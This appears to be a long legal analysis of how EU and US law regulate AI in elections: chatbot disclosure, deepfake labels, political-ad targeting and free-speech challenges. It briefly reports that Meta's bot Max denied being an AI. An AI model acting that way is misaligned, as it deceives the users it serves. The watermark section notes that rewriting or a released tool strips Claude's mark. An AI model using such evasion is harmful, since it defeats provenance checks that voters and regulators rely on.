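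The state has a stronger case if it relies on the last row of the table. It can argue that voters are entitled to know what is texting them, and cite the 6,000 people who would have been wrong or unsure without disclosure. It does not have to prove that anyone voted differently, and the Supreme Court required no such proof for "paid for by" lines in Citizens United. Gallegos and colleagues similarly conclude that an effect on persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring labels. This defence works only if a court applies exacting scrutiny or a more lenient standard, since it would fail under McIntyre.

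Challengers will answer that a label that has no effect advances no government interest. Their best precedent is International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy (1996), in which the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law requiring a label on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont relied on consumers' wish to know, which the court found insufficient for a production method with "no discernable impact on a final product". A campaign can argue that the same is true of AI, because the arguments are identical whether a person or an AI wrote them, and readers give them the same weight. A label that leaves that weight unchanged is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Citizens United.

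The objection is strong for a chatbot that everyone recognises as a chatbot. If 98% of users already know, the notice imposes a small burden for almost no benefit. The objection is much weaker for a bot that texts in a candidate's voice or posts as if it were a neighbour. Election law treats the source of a message as worth knowing even when the words stay the same, and a voter who still agrees with a message after learning that it came from a machine has used that information. A legislature can avoid much of the dispute by requiring the notice only where people are likely to mistake the bot for a person.

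A notice of purpose may be easier to justify than its effect on persuasion suggests. "Rivera's campaign set up this chatbot to win your vote" identifies who is behind the message, much as a "paid for by" line does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice that also disclosed the chatbot's instructions to hide its goal, so nobody yet knows how much of the reduction a plain statement of sponsorship would produce. A state defending such a statement should again rely on what voters learn from it and not cite the halved effect.

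Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat, and they acknowledge that their design cannot show whether a notice affects people's decision to engage at all. A state could fill this gap by commissioning a trial that sends texts with and without the notice to volunteers who are free to ignore them, counts the replies, and asks each person who they thought was writing. The trial should come before the vote on the bill. Under intermediate scrutiny, the Supreme Court has considered evidence gathered after enactment, as it did when Turner Broadcasting returned to the Court in 1997, but a legislature that waits until after enactment to gather evidence invites the criticism that Minnesota received.

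## What the European Union requires of AI in elections

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required anyone who offers a chatbot in the European Union to design it to tell people that it is an AI. The duty applies whatever the chatbot talks about and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising and the Digital Services Act (DSA) on online platforms also matter in elections. All three laws apply directly in all 27 member countries. Whether they are lawful limits on expression is a separate question under European rights law.

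| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act, Article 5) | Anyone who sells or uses the system | February 2, 2025 |
| Notice that people are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | The system's provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in AI output (Article 50) | The system's provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
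| Labels on deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | The deployer | August 2, 2026 |
| Controls on systems meant to influence votes (Annex III) | Mostly the provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Labels, notices and targeting limits for political ads (Regulation 2024/900) | Sponsors and the businesses that make, sell or publish the ads | October 10, 2025 |
| Reduction of election risks (DSA) | Very large platforms and search engines | August 2023 for the first services named |

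The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, set both December dates. Without it, the controls on vote-influencing systems would have started in August 2026.

### The notice that a chatbot is an AI

The AI Act requires the provider to give this notice. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A political party that builds its own chatbot is therefore a provider. If it rents a finished one, it is only a deployer, and the vendor must give the notice.

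Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, approved the text on July 20 but postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its website now lists the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

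The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases. A line in the terms of service or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The chatbot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, a rule that covers bots like Meta's Max, which denied being an AI despite the line under its name. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice and AI companions, but its list of those settings does not include elections.

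Providers may leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are interacting with an AI. To claim this exception, a campaign might cite Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI. The Commission would probably reject that argument, because it allows the exception only when there is "almost no doubt" and not when the system's users include children, elderly people or others who are easier to mislead.

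The Commission says an AI agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. That would give European voters something close to a "paid for by" line on every campaign bot. But Article 50 requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider fined for leaving out the sponsor's name could argue that the Commission had added a duty the legislature did not enact.

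Unlike California's bot law, which applies only to people who intend to mislead, the European rule does not require intent. It also gives less weight to human supervision. A reply needs no notice if a person has properly reviewed and sent it, but the possibility of someone stepping in is not enough. Having a volunteer look briefly at an agent's posts once a week would not meet that standard.

### Marks in the output and Anthropic's watermark

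Providers must also add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and provide a way to detect those marks. The Commission considers the marks insufficient without a detection tool. Systems that only perform standard editing are exempt.

On June 10, 2026, the Commission released a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply with the rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content*). It generally asks providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

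Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among about 190 signatories. In August 2026 it announced that text from new Claude models would carry a hidden watermark, and *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "grey" or "overcast" for a cold day. A random number ordinarily determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can test whether a long run of choices fits the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The method is a version of one Google DeepMind published in 2024.

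The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that users cannot turn the watermark off and that Anthropic first disclosed it in a help-page update. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's acknowledgment that a person's own writing may test positive if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Two days later Anthropic explained that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's choices to detect, but a translation does carry the mark because Claude picks every word. A candidate who writes her own speech in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into German would therefore deliver a speech that tests as AI, and the result would not prove that she hadn't written it.

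The watermark also does little against the persuasion that worries election officials, because it works best on long documents by people who aren't trying to hide anything. Most campaign texts contain too few word choices to test. A thorough rewrite removes the mark, and a developer has already released a tool that he says strips it, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Anthropic's key doesn't work on text from another company's model. Open-source systems fall under the same duty, but anyone running a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

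As of August 14, Anthropic was still working out how outsiders would check a text for the watermark. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark by region, so an American campaign newsletter drafted with a new Claude model carries a mark designed for European law. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user, so it does not expose anonymous writers in the way that concerned Lamo and Calo.

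### Labels on deepfakes and published text

The deployer must provide the visible label. A campaign that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, in a way that people can notice without special software, by the time they first see or hear it. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity does not have to label it, even if she posts it on social media, so the fans who made videos for Spencer Pratt would have been exempt. A volunteer acting for the campaign would have had to label the videos.

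The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic AI-generated handshake between two invented people might need a label if viewers would take it for real footage. Many American laws cover only content that shows a real person doing something she did not do. The Commission wants to catch invented witnesses and fake crowds, which can be as misleading as a fake candidate. But its interpretation strains the word "existing", and an advertiser fined over AI-generated stock footage would have a good ground for appeal. Content can be a deepfake whatever the deployer's intent, and it is enough that it would fool children or elderly people whom the deployer should expect to see it.

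The EU applies a lighter disclosure rule to satire but does not exempt it. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission gives the example of an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Dan Bartel's Montana mailers fit that description quite well. Montana exempted them entirely, but in Europe he would have had to include a discreet notice. The crayon ad against James Talarico is a harder case because it mocked him but also purported to show voters his views. The Commission says the ordinary label applies when a deepfake is both informative and creative.

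The Commission doesn't explain how a satirist can disclose a fake by the time people first see or hear it without weakening the joke. Judge Mendez thought that was impossible when he struck down California's parody label. Small print in a corner may satisfy European regulators, but they have given satirists little guidance so far.

Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Politics and elections qualify, and so do opinions. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the review to be a real examination that includes checking facts, and it expects the responsible person's or organisation's name and contact details to be easy to find. A campaign can publish an AI-drafted leaflet without a label if an official has checked it, but it must label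 automated posts that nobody reviews before publication. A chatbot's answer to one user needs no label under this rule because it is not published.

Regulators may fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million for breaching Article 50. For a business, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For a small business, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Manipulation and systems meant to influence votes

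Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

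Few political chatbots would meet every condition of the ban. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, so the ban does not cover a bot that openly argues for a candidate. A bot that invents facts is clearly deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show that a changed vote is a significant harm to someone, and no court has decided whether it is. The clearest violation would be a bot that tricks people into missing the election, because they would lose their vote.

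Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which are legal but subject to strict controls. One entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that schedules canvassers. From December 2, 2027, providers of listed systems will have to manage risks, document the design, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and test for accuracy. Several of these duties would be hard to defend in American courts, which distrust laws that require a company to assess how its own speech might cause harm.

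Whether the entry covers a system depends on what its provider intends it to do. A general assistant that happens to recommend a candidate is not covered. A party that turns the same assistant into a bot for winning votes becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original developer must help it comply by sharing documentation and technical access. The Digital Omnibus frees a developer from that duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to ban electoral uses in their terms.

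Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the controls unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A campaign could therefore launch a persuasion bot for a spring 2027 election and keep running it for years without logs or accuracy tests, although retraining it on a new model would probably count as a significant change.

### The rules on political advertising

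The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers political ads in any medium, whether or not they are AI-generated. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), it applies to ads that reach people in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based. The legal scholar Max van Drunen says it contains EU law's first definition of political advertising.

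A message counts as political advertising if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting for one, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. It also counts if it is designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. Normally someone pays for the message, but a party's in-house campaign work can also qualify. Ordinary journalism and opinions expressed in a personal capacity do not count.

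Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and the vote or law the ad concerns. The label must link to a notice with details such as the amount spent and the source of the money. The Commission must also run a public repository of online political ads. Van Drunen expects this repository and the platforms' own ad libraries to give researchers data they have not had before.

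The Regulation's limits on targeting are stricter than anything in American law. An online advertiser may use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if it collected the data from that person and she gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The Regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions, even with consent. An advertiser that targets people must disclose whether an AI system helped to select them. The Regulation doesn't require it to disclose that AI wrote the ad. It leaves that to the AI Act.

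Pulse-Z, a European news site, concluded that building a lawful database of potential voters had become nearly impossible. The evidence for such a strict rule is mixed, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Legislators can also justify the rule as protecting privacy, whether or not targeting works.

In the last three months before an election or referendum, businesses may sell related advertising services only to EU citizens, to foreigners who live permanently in the EU and can vote in that election or referendum, and to organisations based in the EU that no outsider controls. This goes further than the American rule in Bluman v. FEC, which did not cover foreign citizens' arguments about issues. But the EU rule applies to sellers of advertising services. A foreign government that runs its own automated accounts doesn't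 buy those services, so the rule would have had little effect on the operators of the bots on X in 2026.

### Google and Meta stop selling political ads

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the Regulation took full effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered ads on social issues. Both companies cited legal uncertainty and the difficulty of operating under the rules. Google objected to a definition of political advertising broad enough to cover many issue ads, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. No law or contract required them to keep selling these ads, and candidates can still post for free on both companies' services.

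Judge Wilkinson had predicted that sellers would withdraw in this way when he ruled against Maryland's ad-archive law. In Europe, the withdrawal removed two of the largest sellers from a system meant to make online political ads visible. The public repository will therefore hold fewer ads to study than legislators expected.

The withdrawal probably hurts small and new parties most, because they relied on cheap ads to reach people who did not already follow them. An established party with a million followers can reach them with unpaid posts. Charities that advertised about climate or migration lost the same channel. The withdrawal also gives parties more reason to run their own chatbots, which do not depend on the ad platforms. Voters also see fewer targeted ads from sponsors they cannot identify, so these effects do not prove that the Regulation was a mistake. But drafters who put disclosure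 duties on ad sellers should expect some of them to stop selling political ads.

### What very large platforms must do

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the serious risks their services create, including negative effects on elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

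The DSA suggests, among other steps, prominently marking fabricated images, audio and video. The Commission notes that this provision applies whatever tool was used, while the AI Act's label covers only fakes made with AI. The clip in which Kamala Harris's campaign cut off JD Vance's sentence could have been made with ordinary editing software. The AI Act would then not cover it, but a platform might still have to consider it under the DSA.

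In March 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how these services should handle elections. It recommends that they set up teams that know the country and its language, direct users to official information about voting, limit the spread of content that fact-checkers have found false, and prepare for incidents during the campaign. It also recommends that services that could be used to create deepfakes make them recognisable as deepfakes, and that chatbots point users to official sources on voting. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that does not follow them has to show that its own measures are equally effective.

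California's AB 2655 made platforms responsible for individual fakes, whereas the DSA's election duty concerns the platform's system as a whole, so missing a single video is not in itself a breach. This gives platforms more freedom to choose their methods but less certainty about what is enough. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings later that month to examine whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to the election.

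### A party's chatbot under all three laws

Suppose Rivera leads a party in an EU country. Six weeks before a national election, the party launches a chatbot that messages voters on their phones and argues for her.

The party is the bot's provider because it builds the bot on another company's model and runs it under the party's name. The bot's first message must therefore make clear that the voter is talking to an AI and, if the Commission is right, that the AI acts for Rivera's party. The replies need machine-readable marks, which the party can usually get from the model's developer, though marks in short replies may be undetectable. The replies need no visible AI label, because a private conversation is not published text. If the bot sends a voice message in a clone of Rivera's voice, the party must label it as a deepfake even with her consent, because listeners would still think she had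 recorded it.

The messages also count as political advertising because they come from a party. If the party pays a vendor to send them, the vendor has to attach the political-ad label and a link to the notice. If party staff do all the work themselves, the party can argue that only businesses providing advertising services have to add the label. That argument is weak for a large campaign because the definition of political advertising deliberately includes in-house work. A careful party would add the label anyway.

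Choosing the recipients is the hardest part. The party cannot buy a list of phone numbers and pick the undecided voters from it. It may write to people who gave it their data and agreed to receive targeted political advertising. It may also write to its own members and subscribers without that consent, so long as it doesn't use their personal data to select among them. If the bot tailored later messages to what each voter had told it, as American vendors' bots do, it would soon be profiling voters by political opinion, which is prohibited even with their consent.

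The DSA adds little while the conversation stays private, because its duties for very large platforms do not cover ordinary private messages. If the party also lets the bot reply to people under public posts on a large social network, the network must consider such accounts when it assesses election risks, and it may limit or label them.

Any voter may complain about a missing AI notice to the market surveillance authority that enforces the AI Act in the party's country. If the voter had instead been using a developer's own assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office would have sole authority over the developer. A complaint about targeting would go to the data protection authority, so a voter who thinks the bot both failed to disclose that it was AI and misused her data would have to file two complaints.

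## Testing the European rules against European rights law

A party or company that objects to these rules can argue that they breach either of two texts. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member countries when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is its final interpreter. The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty among 46 countries, including every EU member, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it.

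Article 11 of the Charter and Article 10 of the Convention both give everyone the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". The listener's right is therefore written into the European texts, whereas American courts had to work it out case by case. This makes it easier to apply the law to a chatbot with no human speaker. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that the Convention covers a model's output because people have a right to receive it. Readers could bring a complaint even though the model never could. When Turkey blocked all of YouTube to keep people away from ten web pages, law professors who used the site complained to the Strasbourg court and won.

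Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Journal of Free Speech Law), reaches the same conclusion under the global standard on free expression, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States and all EU countries have ratified. She argues that people have a right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output, and a right to impart that output when they share it as part of their own speech. A government that restricts either right must meet Article 19's conditions. Bassini adds a caution that applies to both arguments. If the law covers AI output, the state has to justify restricting it, but it may well succeed.

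### The test step by step

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting a right, and Article 10(2) of the Convention has a similar list. A judge who combined them would ask five questions.

1. Does the rule interfere with expression? A ban does, and so does a compulsory notice, though far less.
2. Does the law provide for the interference clearly enough for people to foresee it? In 2020 Hungary lost a case against the Two-Tailed Dog Party, a satirical party whose app let voters post anonymous photographs of their ballots. Officials had fined the party under a principle so vague that nobody could have known it covered the app.
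3. Does the rule respect the essence of the right? Only the Charter asks this. A law that stopped people from discussing politics with a chatbot at all might fail here, whatever its purpose.
4. Does it pursue an accepted aim? Fair elections do not appear on the Convention's list, but the Strasbourg court counts them among "the rights of others".
5. Is it proportionate? The rule must help to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and not cost more in lost expression than it gains.

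Most cases are decided on the last question. The Strasbourg court allows governments some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, but this margin is normally narrow for political speech. Under Article 52(3), the Charter must protect expression at least as well as the Convention does, so the Strasbourg cases also matter for EU laws.

### Money and airtime

Bowman v. United Kingdom (1998) concerned a law that made it a crime for anyone without a candidate's authority to spend more than £5 on publications promoting that candidate during an election. Phyllis Bowman, who ran an anti-abortion group, arranged the distribution of some 1.5 million leaflets before the 1992 election. According to the Law Gazette, the leaflets told voters how candidates intended to vote on abortion. A court acquitted her because prosecutors had charged her too late, but she complained to the European Court of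 Human Rights. The Court accepted that a state may cap spending to keep candidates on an equal footing, but it ruled for Bowman by 14 votes to 6 because the £5 cap was, in practice, a total barrier to publishing her information.

Britain responded by raising the cap to £500. An American court would strike that cap down as well. In Buckley v. Valeo, the Supreme Court called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech so that others can be better heard, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts that purpose as legitimate.

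Norway banned all political advertising on television. In 2003 the station TV Vest broadcast spots for the small Pensioners Party, and the media authority fined the station. In *TV Vest AS & Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* (2008), the Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation. Norway argued that the ban stopped rich groups from dominating the debate, but the Pensioners Party was not rich. News programmes hardly mentioned the party, so paid spots were its only way onto television. The judges also gave little weight to Norway's argument about free elections, because the ban applied all year.

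Five years later, in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a very similar British ban by nine votes to eight. Ó Fathaigh (2013) explains in *Animal Defenders v UK* that an animal-rights group had wanted to broadcast an advert in which a girl plays a primate in a cage. The ban covered the advert although no election was near. The majority relied on how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. The majority also noted that the group could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet, and that British parties received free airtime, which Norway had not guaranteed. Ó Fathaigh criticises the majority for departing from the earlier cases and inventing a new method, and the two judgments are hard to reconcile on whether a ban may run all year.

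The new method applies to general rules, which cover a whole category of speech without regard to the individual case. The majority held that the central question for such rules is whether the legislature stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it could have chosen something less restrictive. An American state defending a ban under strict scrutiny has to show that no less restrictive rule would achieve its aim, which Britain did not have to show.

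The British ban also survived because television is powerful. European judges treat a medium's influence as a reason to regulate it, which Sorrell v. IMS Health does not allow American legislatures to do. A European government could therefore rely directly on the experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers. But the majority thought that information online has less impact than broadcasting because people choose what to look at. That reasoning applies to a voter who opens a chatbot, but not to one who receives an unexpected text from a bot.

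### False statements before a vote

European states also have more freedom to act against campaign lies, though they must prove more than that a statement was wrong.

During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer who represented one of the candidates, handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. In Salov v. Ukraine (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. Salov had not written the story, the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive voters, and very few people had seen it. The judges added that Article 10 does not prohibit people from discussing or sharing information they strongly suspect is untrue. A law that punished everyone who shared a deepfake would conflict with this ruling. The AI Act largely avoids the problem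 because its labelling duty falls on the deployer who uses AI to make the fake.

Poland has had a procedure since 1998 in which a judge must decide within 24 hours whether campaign material is false. *Summary Judicial Proceedings as a Measure for Electoral Disinformation* notes that scholars have rarely studied it, although courts have used it against both printed and online material. In October 2006, a court used it against Zenon Brzeziński, a municipal council candidate whose brochure accused the mayor of mismanaging the water supply and a councillor of benefiting from a grant of 100,000 zlotys. The court telephoned him at 10.30 a.m. to summon him to a hearing at 1.30 p.m. that day, which he did not attend. The judge banned the brochure and ordered him to apologise on the front pages of two local newspapers and pay 5,000 zlotys to charity. He had 24 hours to appeal, but the court's written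 reasons reached him after the deadline.

In *Brzeziński c. Pologne* (2019), the Strasbourg court found a violation but accepted fast proceedings in principle, agreeing that states need to correct "fake news" about candidates quickly. It faulted the Polish judges for calling Brzeziński's claims lies without asking whether they had a credible factual basis or whether he had taken reasonable care, and for requiring him to prove that they were true. The combined penalties could also frighten other people away from local politics. Voorhoof (2019), in *Brzeziński v. Poland*, points out that the judgment came twelve years after the complaint. The supposedly rapid Polish proceedings had lasted until five months after the election.

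In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), the court found no violation when Polish judges used the same kind of procedure against a local journalist for untrue statements about a candidate, because this time they had weighed the competing interests and given adequate reasons. A European state could therefore probably let a judge order a quick correction of a fabricated recording of a candidate, if the defendant had a real chance to answer. In the United States, courts struck down laws on campaign falsehoods in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* and *Ex parte Stafford*, and a similar procedure would face strict scrutiny.

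### Upload filters and over-blocking

The Luxembourg court has dealt with a different danger, that companies will delete lawful speech to protect themselves. A 2019 EU copyright directive makes large platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they do their best to block works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul that duty. In Poland v. Parliament and Council (C-401/19), decided on April 26, 2022, the Court agreed that platforms could comply only by using automatic filters, and that the filters limit users' freedom of expression. It held the EU legislature responsible for that limit even though private companies would run the software. It upheld the duty all the same, because the directive came with safeguards:

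- Platforms may not block lawful uploads, and a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would breach Article 11.
- Users may post quotations, criticism and parody, and platforms must tell them so.
- The duty to block begins only when a rights holder supplies the necessary information about a work.
- Platforms do not have to monitor everything, or block uploads whose unlawfulness they would have to assess for themselves.
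- Users can complain about a block and have a person review it.

A duty to filter out unlabelled political deepfakes would have trouble meeting these conditions. Software might match a copy of a known fake, but it cannot reliably recognise a joke or determine whether a minister spoke the words in a clip. A European version of California's AB 2655 would need at least a parody exception and an appeal for users whose genuine posts were removed.

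The Court of Justice also repeated that, when several measures are suitable, the legislature must choose the least onerous. On paper, this test is stricter than the one the European Court of Human Rights applies to general rules, so a challenger would rather argue before the Court of Justice that a less onerous measure was available.

### How a challenge reaches a court

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit |
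|---|---|---|
| Annulment action against the EU law itself | Member countries and EU institutions; companies and citizens almost never | Two months from publication, plus short extensions |
| Annulment action against a Commission decision, such as a fine | Whoever the decision is addressed to | Two months from notification, plus a short extension |
| Reference from a national court | The judge, usually at the request of someone whom a national authority has fined | None |
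| Complaint in Strasbourg | Anyone whose rights a state has affected, after using up national appeals | Four months from the final national decision |

The deadline for directly challenging Regulation 2024/900 or the AI Act passed in 2024. The Digital Omnibus opened a new period for challenging its own amendments, but that period ended in autumn 2026. A political party would therefore have to break a rule, be fined by its national authority and ask a national judge to refer the question of the rule's validity to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. National judges may not declare an EU law invalid, so a judge who doubts the rule has to refer it, and an answer usually takes more than a year. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the weakest route because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. A complaint there has to name a member country, and the court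 presumes that a country with no choice about applying an EU rule has respected the Convention.

No challenge to Regulation 2024/900 had come to light by early December 2026. It is less certain that Article 50 of the AI Act had gone unchallenged. Its chatbot notice requirement had applied for only four months, so any dispute would probably still be before a national authority or court and could easily go unreported. A lawyer should check the Court of Justice's register before relying on either point.

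Cases about the Digital Services Act show how a company can raise rights arguments by challenging a decision addressed to it. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, arguing that the Act's extra duties violated the Charter. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the action in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). NKL Associates is challenging the duty to publish an archive of advertisements. The General Court refused to suspend that duty in February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *NKL Associates lawsuit against the European Commission* lists the main case as under deliberation. The ruling would be useful for assessing the public repository of political ads under Regulation 2024/900.

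### The chatbot notice

Rivera's party could cite Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment to argue that the notice achieves nothing and so cannot be necessary. The notice also forces a party to add words to its own political message.

A court would probably reject the argument. A one-line notice at the start of a conversation burdens the party very little, and the AI Act already exempts providers when the AI is obvious. Nearly everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but a voter who gets a friendly text may not. The EU can defend the notice as information for that voter, as an American state would.

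The Commission's addition to Article 50, which says an AI agent must also name its sponsor, is more vulnerable because a fine based on it could fail the second question, whether the law provides for it. The addition would also affect people who run a bot anonymously to criticise a mayor. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* warns that rules on identifying authors could restrict the right to speak anonymously under international law. The European Court of Human Rights gave this concern some support in 2021, when it ruled against Austria because courts there had ordered a newspaper to identify readers who attacked politicians in its comment section, without weighing the readers' anonymity. Regulation 2024/900 gives the EU a firmer basis for requiring a party's bot to name its sponsor, since it expressly requires political ads to name theirs.

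### The deepfake label and satire

The objection is that a satirist cannot tell what the law requires. Because fines can be large and there is little guidance on how to label a joke without spoiling it, a cautious satirist would label everything heavily or publish nothing.

European judges give satire strong protection. In Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria (2007), an Austrian court had banned the exhibition of a painting that showed a politician, among other public figures, in a sexual scene. The Strasbourg court held that the ban violated freedom of expression, since satire deliberately exaggerates and distorts reality and states must take particular care before interfering with it. A large fine on someone like Dan Bartel for not labelling a depiction of a petrol pump spilling banknotes would almost certainly violate that right too.

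The labelling requirement would probably survive a Charter challenge. The Court of Justice prefers to interpret a law in line with the Charter rather than annul it, and the wording of the satire rule leaves ample room to accept a disclosure in the caption or credits. The state would have more difficulty defending the Commission's broad reading of "existing persons", which includes invented people and is open to the same foreseeability complaint on which Hungary lost. A challenger therefore has a better chance against an individual fine than against Article 50 as a whole.

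### The limits on ad targeting

Of the three rules, this one restricts political speech most. Its strictest part bars profiling by political opinion even with the voter's consent. The EU's general data protection law usually accepts such consent, so a voter may let a bookshop, but not a party, profile her by her politics. Small parties probably lost most when Google and Meta stopped selling political ads. They can cite TV Vest, and they can cite the upload-filter case to argue that the EU legislature is responsible for how companies responded to its law.

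The EU has a good answer to the last point. Platforms could not comply with the copyright directive without filters, but Google and Meta could have kept selling political ads that used no personal data. Parties can also still post, send leaflets and write to their members, much like the alternatives that led to the British advertising ban being upheld. Data protection is also a Charter right, under Article 8, so the Court would be balancing two rights, and it has often ruled firmly in favor of privacy.

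The part of the rule most likely to be struck down is its refusal to accept consent. Personal information had only a small effect on persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which weakens any claim that the ban protects elections. The EU would have to argue that people click "agree" without understanding it. A court could accept that and uphold the whole rule, but it could also ask why explicit, separate consent is enough for other kinds of personal data in the same law.

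### What an American legislature could copy

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, describes the United States as the most speech-protective country in its comparison of AI laws. Meeting the international standard Aswad describes would also do little to help a state defend its rule in court, because the Senate declared when it ratified the Covenant that American courts could not enforce it directly.

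Of the three rules, a state could copy only the chatbot notice nearly whole. For a campaign's bot, courts would apply exacting scrutiny, and the European exception for chatbots that are obviously AI would help the state show narrow tailoring. For a chatbot that a company sells, Zauderer review would probably apply. The European rule also has an advantage over California's bot law because it covers chatbots on every subject instead of singling out elections. A state that copied it should still exempt hobbyists and artists, who have the strongest claim to strict scrutiny.

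The deepfake label would fail as written because it covers satire and would face the strict scrutiny that defeated California's parody label. In that case, Judge Mendez objected to any compulsory disclaimer on parody, so a discreet notice might fail too. To have a fair chance under exacting scrutiny, an American drafter would have to exempt satire entirely and regulate only political committees, as California's AB 2355 does.

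Courts would apply strict scrutiny to limits on ad targeting and almost certainly strike them down. The limits apply only to political messages, which makes them content-based, and they stop a campaign from choosing its audience. In Sorrell the Supreme Court struck down a much narrower Vermont limit on using data for marketing. But it suggested that the state would have had a stronger case with a broad privacy law that allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances. A state that wants to stop campaigns from profiling voters could try a similarly broad privacy law that covers shops, data brokers and political parties.

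## Writing a rule clause by clause: a worked example

A US state legislator worried about the crayon ad and the texting bots might start with a draft like this:

> Any AI content that could mislead voters must carry a large warning. Online platforms must remove any content that lacks the warning. Anyone may sue a person or company that breaks this rule.

Almost every part of it repeats a mistake that has already lost in court.

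| Words in the draft | Defect | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI content" | Covers a stock handshake as well as a fabricated speech | Babylon Bee v. Lopez, on Hawaii's undefined "digital technology" |
| "could mislead" | Punishes a risk that officials have to predict, when no one has suffered harm | Kohls v. Bonta, on California's AB 2839 |
| "must carry a large warning" | Makes speakers, including satirists, discredit their own message, and sets no limit on size | Kohls v. Bonta; NIFLA v. Becerra, on size |
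| "platforms must remove" | Treats platforms as publishers of other people's posts, which Section 230 forbids | Kohls v. Bonta, on AB 2655 |
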